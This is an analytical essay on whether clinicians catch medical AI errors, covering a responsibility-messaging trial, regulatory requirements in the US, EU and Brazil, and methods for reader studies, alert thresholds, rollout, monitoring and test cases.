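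Each physician diagnosed ten written cases adapted from the national licensing examination. They answered first, then saw a diagnosis and reasoning from GPT-5.2. If the two diagnoses differed, they could change theirs. One group read that the physician bore full responsibility, and another read that physicians and the AI's developers shared responsibility equally. A "dynamic" group saw reminders of their accountability when they and the AI disagreed. The control group saw none of these messages.

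| | Final accuracy | Difference from control, in points (95% interval) | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | – | 0.150 |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | +0.4 (−8.9 to 9.8) | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | −9.6 (−19.9 to 0.7) | 0.383 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | +12.5 (4.3 to 20.7) | 0.040 |

Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made no detectable difference. This is weak evidence against rules like Brazil's, because the confidence interval includes both a benefit and a harm of about nine points, and physicians in the control group probably already assumed they were responsible. An on-screen statement also doesn't carry the threat of a real lawsuit.

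The reminders in the dynamic group look more promising, with about one more correct diagnosis in every eight cases. Liu and Wu suggest that the reminders reduce automation bias by making physicians check more carefully. Yet physicians in the dynamic group agreed with the AI and changed their answers more often than those in the control group, so the reminders may mainly have led them to accept good advice that others rejected. The trial cannot show whether the physicians caught more of the AI's mistakes, because the researchers planted no errors and did not report results separately for cases the AI got wrong.

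The result for equal responsibility is harder to explain. Physicians in that group changed their answers about as often as those in the dynamic group. They ended up less accurate than the control group, though that difference could be due to chance. Liu and Wu suggest that sharing responsibility made them less careful, but did not measure how responsible the physicians felt.

The 0.040 gap between confidence and correctness is probably a difference between averages. If the researchers had compared the two case by case, a gap that small would mean that physicians were almost certain when right and had almost no confidence when wrong. A difference between averages would show that the dynamic group was not overconfident overall, but not that its members knew which answers were wrong.

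There are other reasons for caution. The physicians knew what they had been told about responsibility, most were under 40, and reminders may lose their effect as people get used to them. Each of the four groups also had exactly 24 physicians. The simple randomisation the researchers describe would produce equal groups only about once in a thousand trials, so the platform may have filled the groups to a quota.

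Even if the reminders work, they appear only when the physician and the AI disagree. When both make the same mistake, the physician moves on to the next case without a reminder.

### Whether regulators should demand evidence

| Rule | What it expects of the clinician | Evidence that clinicians catch errors |
|---|---|---|
| US exemption | Can review the basis for the advice | Usability tests in some cases, with no required result |
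| EU Article 14 | Can understand and override the system, and stays aware of automation bias | Tests for compliance, with no required catch rate |
| EU Article 4 | Receives support in learning about AI | None |
| Brazilian resolution | Judges the advice critically and takes responsibility | None |

None of these rules requires a developer or hospital to show that clinicians with the intended training catch a given share of the tool's errors. The best argument for requiring such evidence is that regulators already rely on clinicians to catch these errors. The American exemption and Brazil's medium-risk category both relax other controls because a clinician is supposed to be checking. Professional qualifications are a poor substitute for this evidence, since even the experienced British screening readers tested by Taib and colleagues did much worse on the cancers that the AI missed.

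A requirement would also make developers specify who the users are. A tool tested with cardiologists could be much less safe with family doctors, who may be less able to recognise its errors. Under current rules, a developer can describe the intended user in a sentence and leave the hospital to check whether its staff fit the description.

One objection to testing whether clinicians resist bad advice is that they can pass by distrusting all advice. The dermatologists studied by Küper and colleagues rarely accepted the AI's corrections, so they would pass such a test while gaining almost nothing from the tool. A fair test would also have to count how much clinicians benefit from correct advice.

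Requiring clinicians to catch a high share of a tool's errors could also keep useful tools from patients. An accurate tool may reduce missed cases overall even if clinicians rarely correct it. Regulators do not ask doctors to prove that they can catch a colleague's mistakes before relying on a second opinion. Testing also costs money that small developers may not have, and the results may no longer hold once the software or its users change.

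These objections are stronger against a fixed pass mark than against a duty to measure and publish. They are also weaker for exempt software, because the clinician's review is the reason for the exemption and no regulator has checked the product beforehand. The FDA could begin by expecting usability tests of all exempt software, including cases where the software gives wrong advice. However, FDA guidance is not binding, and the statute refers only to what developers intend. For software that regulators already review, developers who run reader studies could start by reporting results separately for cases the tool got right and cases it got wrong, and for each level of reader training, which would take little extra work.

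## Testing and monitoring a system as its users' training changes

The American, European and Brazilian rules do not require proof that clinicians catch a tool's errors, so a hospital that wants this evidence has to collect it itself. It also has to test more than once, because results from today's radiologists may not hold for residents who have always worked with the software. The hospital and the developer can divide the work into four steps: a reader study, the choice of an alert threshold, a staged introduction, and monitoring for as long as clinicians use the tool.

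### Existing standards

Several checklists set out what researchers should report about such evaluations. One of them, DECIDE-AI, covers the first small studies of a tool in live clinical use. According to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, Vasey and colleagues developed it with 151 experts and 20 stakeholder groups, and it focuses on clinical usefulness, safety, human factors and preparation for larger trials. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reprints the checklist, under which researchers should describe the tool's intended users and should consider stating in the abstract how many users took part and which human factors they evaluated.

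Two other checklists cover trials. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, a 2026 review, explains that SPIRIT-AI is for a trial's protocol and CONSORT-AI is for its final report. The report should cover the skills users need, how they interact with the AI, and the cases in which errors occurred. Both checklists set standards for reporting, not performance, so a trial could comply with them even if clinicians caught none of the tool's errors.

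The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices distinguishes the performance of the software alone from that of the "human-device team". For software that helps clinicians interpret images, the main evidence is usually a reader study with the intended users. The guidance also recommends that developers describe the training they expect users to have or receive, and plan how to monitor performance after the device goes on sale.

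The guidance is not binding and is still a draft. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the FDA has made finalising it a priority for the 2027 fiscal year. The agency also plans to draft advice on generative AI, which includes language models. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for public comments on how to evaluate generative AI devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. It has withdrawn its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026).

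### A reader study with the intended users

A reader study with senior specialists cannot show whether a tool is safe for family doctors and residents to use. The study needs enough people from each training group, and each person should judge every case both with and without the tool, several weeks apart. Whether a person starts with or without the tool should be random, so that the researchers do not mistake the effect of practice for an effect of the tool.

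The researchers should then sort the results by what the tool did:

- It correctly flagged a diseased patient.
- It wrongly flagged a healthy patient.
- It raised no correct flag for a diseased patient.
- It raised no flag for a healthy patient.

Cases that the software fails to flag are rare, so the researchers will have to collect extra ones. They should use real errors rather than invented ones.

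Some software also rejects images that it classes as too poor to analyse. The FDA gives the example of two skin-disease apps with the same diagnostic model, one of which rejects more images. That app may look more accurate only because it has discarded the difficult cases. A fair reader study would keep the rejected images and count any diseased patients among them as unflagged cases.

The FDA's list of subgroups for analysis includes the user's skill level "when relevant", but not whether the tool was right, so developers would have to add that. The study also doesn't need enough data to test a subgroup statistically unless the developer makes a specific claim about it. A developer could include a few residents, report their average, and miss a large difference.

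Because each person judges each case twice, the researchers can count how often the tool changed the outcome. Povyakalo and colleagues call a decision "aided" if the reader was right only with the tool and "hindered" if the reader was right only without it. The tool's average effect is the difference between the two, so reporting both would reveal gains and losses that cancel out in the average.

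When developers rely on user training to control a known risk, such as misreading a risk score, the FDA suggests that the evaluation may include the training programme itself. Researchers could randomly assign readers to take the programme before or after the study, a comparison that the Lahore trials lacked.

To estimate the tool's overall effect in a clinic, the researchers can weight each result by how often that kind of case occurs there. Alberdi and colleagues call these estimates preliminary, partly because automation bias probably varies with how common the disease is.

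### Choosing the alert threshold

Most detection software produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which the score triggers a flag. A lower threshold flags more diseased patients and more healthy ones. The FDA recommends that developers report performance at each available setting and describe which users may change the setting and what training those users need.

The best setting depends on the users as well as the software. In the invented screening example, 100 of 10,000 people have the disease, and group B has had less unaided practice than group A. This table adds two more settings and assumes that the clinicians respond to each flag, or to its absence, as they did before.

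| Per 10,000 people screened | Few flags | Original setting | Many flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased people flagged (of 100) | 75 | 85 | 93 |
| Healthy people flagged (of 9,900) | 495 | 990 | 1,980 |
| **Misses, group A** | **13.8** | **10.3** | **7.5** |
| **Misses, group B** | **21.5** | **13.7** | **7.5** |
| **False alarms, group A** | **287** | **376** | **554** |
| **False alarms, group B** | **245** | **441** | **832** |

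Each change of setting affects group B just over twice as much as group A, because group B's decisions depend more on the flags. But the number of false alarms added for each additional patient found is nearly the same in both groups. It is about 25 when moving from few flags to the original setting, and about 63 when moving from the original setting to many flags. A hospital that would accept 25 but not 63 should keep the original setting for both groups.

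When the tool flags many cases, the two groups miss the same number of patients, but group B raises 50% more false alarms than group A.

Clinicians' habits would probably change with the setting, so the calculation cannot replace a test. Alberdi and colleagues point out that when most prompts are false, the absence of a prompt is more informative than its presence. Readers may then assume more readily that unmarked images are normal. They may also dismiss a correct prompt because it is near obviously false ones. The researchers should repeat at least part of the reader study at the chosen setting.

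Alberdi and colleagues also suggest adjusting the software for each reader. But a hospital would first need reliable information about each reader's weaknesses, and would have to update the settings as those weaknesses changed.

### Introducing the tool in stages

A hospital can begin by running the software without showing clinicians its output. This shows whether the alert threshold needs adjusting for local patients, as it did in the British study of Google's mammography AI. It also lets the hospital record how each clinician performs on ordinary patients without the tool, a baseline it can no longer collect once everyone uses the tool.

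The silent run also shows how often the software and the clinicians miss the same patients. This overlap limited the benefit of prompts in the British mammogram trial. Some of these patients will be diagnosed only months or years later, so the hospital should keep the software's original output.

Next, a small group of clinicians can use the tool with real patients while researchers watch how the clinicians respond. DECIDE-AI covers this stage. For complex devices, the FDA suggests a study of how users interpret the output and act on it. If the software records each clinician's opinion before and after the flag appears, the researchers can see which decisions the flag changed. The group should include some of the least experienced people who will use the tool later.

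The hospital can then extend the tool to other teams or sites in random order, so that those still waiting provide a comparison. Before starting, the hospital should decide how large an increase in misses or false alarms would lead it to halt the rollout.

During an introduction lasting a few months, extra false alarms will become apparent much sooner than extra misses. A second clinician could read some of the unflagged examinations without seeing the first clinician's decision. This would protect some patients and give early evidence of what the first clinician overlooks.

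### What to measure once the tool is in use

The measures should show how clinicians respond when the tool is right and when it is wrong. This table gives them for the original setting of the invented example, alongside summary figures that hospitals might find easier to collect.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the tool when it is right | 98.0% | 99.5% |
| Agreement with the tool when it is wrong | 20.3% | 40.6% |
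| Unflagged cases detected | 60% | 20% |
| False flags dismissed | 80% | 60% |
| Overall accuracy | 96.1% | 95.5% |
| Override rate (share of all outputs rejected) | 9.8% | 6.4% |
| Overrides that were correct | 81% | 93% |

Overall accuracy differs little between the groups because almost all of the people are healthy. Someone who called all 10,000 people healthy would be right 99% of the time, more often than either group, but would miss every patient.

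The override rate is no better, because a low rate could mean that the tool is excellent or that nobody is checking it, and a high rate could mean careful checking or blanket distrust. Even the share of overrides that were correct is misleading. Group B has the better figure, 93%, because it rarely recalls anyone the tool has not flagged and so makes few mistaken recalls, but it also finds few of the patients the tool missed.

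Suppose group A's detection of unflagged cases fell from 60% to 20% and nothing else changed. Its misses would rise by nearly 60%, from 10.3 to 16.3 per 10,000 people. But its overall accuracy would fall only from 96.14% to 96.08%, and its override rate from 9.83% to 9.77%. Its agreement with the tool when the tool is wrong would rise only from 20.3% to 20.9%, because false flags far outnumber unflagged cases. The hospital would have to measure detection of unflagged cases separately to notice the change.

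That measure does not show why clinicians miss unflagged cases, so the hospital also needs to schedule sessions with the tool off. If group B's clinicians find 25% of similar cases in those sessions, they mostly lack the skill and need practice. If they find 55%, they have the skill but use it less when the tool raises no flag, and the hospital might have them record an opinion before they see the tool's output.

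Some of these sessions should come soon after normal use of the tool, as in the Polish colonoscopy study. Others should come after several weeks without it, as in the Norwegian study, to test whether a skill has lasted.

### Why routine cases are not enough

The number of cases a hospital needs depends on how large a difference it wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two shares, *p*₁ and *p*₂, with a two-sided test at the 5% level, each group needs approximately:

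*n* = [1.96 × √(2 × *p̄* × (1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁ × (1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂ × (1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p̄* is the average of the two shares. The next table converts the result into a number of screening examinations, using the example's rates of 15 unflagged cases and 990 false flags per 10,000 people.

| Difference to detect | Cases needed per group | Examinations per group |
|---|---|---|
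| False flags dismissed, 80% or 60% | 82 | 830 |
| Unflagged cases found, 60% or 20% | 23 | 15,000 |
| Unflagged cases found, 60% or 50% | about 390 | 260,000 |

A group that reads 50,000 examinations a year would provide enough false flags in about a week. Collecting enough unflagged cases would take about four months to detect the very large difference and more than five years to detect the ten-point difference. By then, the weaker group would have missed about 39 more patients than the stronger one, and the developer would probably have changed the software.

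Even these figures are optimistic, because a cancer screening programme may have to wait two years or more to learn which unflagged people were sick. This delay is the main reason to use test cases with known answers. If each of 20 clinicians read one unflagged test case a week, the group would read 390 cases in about 20 weeks.

The formula treats every decision as independent, but some clinicians are consistently better than others. The hospital must allow for this if it wants to draw conclusions about a training programme and not just about the people tested. If each clinician reads 20 test cases and the correlation between decisions by the same person is 0.05, the number of decisions needed in each group nearly doubles to about 760, which requires 38 clinicians. A handful of residents would be too few, however many cases each one read.

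### Test cases in routine work

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) showed in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* that test cases can work in a busy clinic. Over nine months, they mixed 100 old mammograms, half of them with cancer, into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists at a large academic hospital. The mammograms had fictitious names and dates of birth, and no radiologist reported recognising one as a test.

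The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers in the clinic. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where they missed 12% of the cancers. They raised false alarms on 20% of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. Evans and colleagues attribute the extra misses mainly to the rarity of cancer in screening, although in the laboratory the radiologists also knew they were in a study. A reader study may therefore greatly underestimate how many cancers clinicians miss at work.

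The 50 cancers were fewer than four per radiologist, so the results describe the department, not individuals. The mammograms also had overlays from detection software, but Evans and colleagues did not separate the cancers the software had marked from those it had not. A hospital would need to separate them to measure omission errors.

Airports use test cases routinely. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes software that adds an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. At the European airport studied, security officers caught 88% of these items. At many airports, EU rules require officers who score too low to retrain and pass a test before they resume screening.

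Test cases may also improve performance. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a letter T that appeared in a tenth of the images. They found more of the Ts, without raising more false alarms, when the researchers mixed in 50 test images that contained a T and showed them the answer afterwards.

The benefit was mostly limited to targets like those in the test images. In another experiment, students looked for either a T or an O, and one letter made up 80% of the test targets. Detection of that letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, while detection of the other rose only from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be due to chance. If the same holds for radiologists, a hospital whose test cases were all calcifications might improve detection of calcifications but not of other cancers, and its monitoring results would then look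 better than its real performance.

#### Cost, frequency and trust

To use test cases, Evans and colleagues had to create patient records, link them to images and medical histories, and keep the results out of official reports. They call the process challenging, but think it could become a relatively unobtrusive audit if hospitals made it routine.

Poor test cases can also teach the wrong skill. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 security officers rate 600 of the airport's test images. The officers judged that 34% had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images of loose items in trays but only 8% of images of bags. An officer who learned to spot fakes could score well without getting better at finding weapons. Hospitals can largely avoid this by using complete examinations from past patients, as Evans and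 colleagues did.

Adding test cases also makes disease appear more common than it is. In the invented example, a clinician who reads 5,000 examinations a year would normally encounter seven or eight unflagged cases. Twenty test cases would raise that to 27 or 28, and the clinician might start to search unflagged images more carefully. If the hospital inserts test cases all year, this extra care becomes part of normal practice, and the results are representative. If it inserts them for only two months, the results may overstate how carefully clinicians search during the other ten.

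The objection about trust is harder to answer. Alberdi and colleagues suggested occasional test cases with wrong prompts but expected the idea to be controversial. Clinicians may resent secret tests, especially if managers use the scores to discipline them. They might also protect their scores by recalling more people, which would cause false alarms among real patients. Evans and colleagues obtained written consent from all 14 radiologists. A hospital could similarly tell clinicians that test cases exist without saying when they will appear. It could also include healthy cases, so that recalling everyone earns a poor score, and report results by group.

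Clinicians should also learn the answer after each test case. Becker and colleagues found that test images helped even without feedback, but students who received feedback were more accurate overall.

Not every specialty can use this method. Endoscopy departments can't add a fictitious patient to a colonoscopy list, so they would have to rely on recorded videos and days without AI. Doctors who use a language model while talking to patients would need separate simulated consultations, and they would know they were being tested.

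### When to evaluate again

A software update is the most obvious reason for a new evaluation, because a hospital may receive a version that no regulator has examined separately. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that a change to an approved device generally requires a further submission, but not if the change follows a plan agreed in advance and the device remains safe and effective.

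The hospital can start by running its library of test cases through the new version to see which flags have changed. Suppose the old version flagged 85 of 100 diseased patients. The update flags ten of the 15 that the old version missed but stops flagging two of the 85, so it now flags 93. Clinicians may have learned to trust the tool on cases like those two. If the update fails in a new way, the hospital should repeat the reader study with those cases.

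A system also needs to be tested with users again when its display or alert threshold changes, even if the model stays the same. In Patterson and Kunar's experiments, the wording of a computer message affected how many cancers people missed.

A new group of users needs its own reader study and staged introduction. The hospital may need to set a different alert threshold for the new group, or have a second reader check the group's unflagged examinations.

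A shortened training programme is easy to overlook because the software and the users' job title stay the same. In its draft, the FDA says manufacturers should monitor changes in the context in which people use a device, which could reasonably include changes in training. But the manufacturer may not hear of such a change, so the training programme should notify the hospitals that employ its graduates.

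Before the programme shortens its training, it should test how well the last residents trained the old way perform with and without the tool. It can then give the same test to the first residents who complete the shorter version. With eight residents in each group, 40 unflagged cases per resident and the same correlation of 0.05, the comparison would have an 80% chance of finding a fall in the detection rate from 60% to about 41%. To find smaller losses, several programmes would have to use the same test and pool their results.
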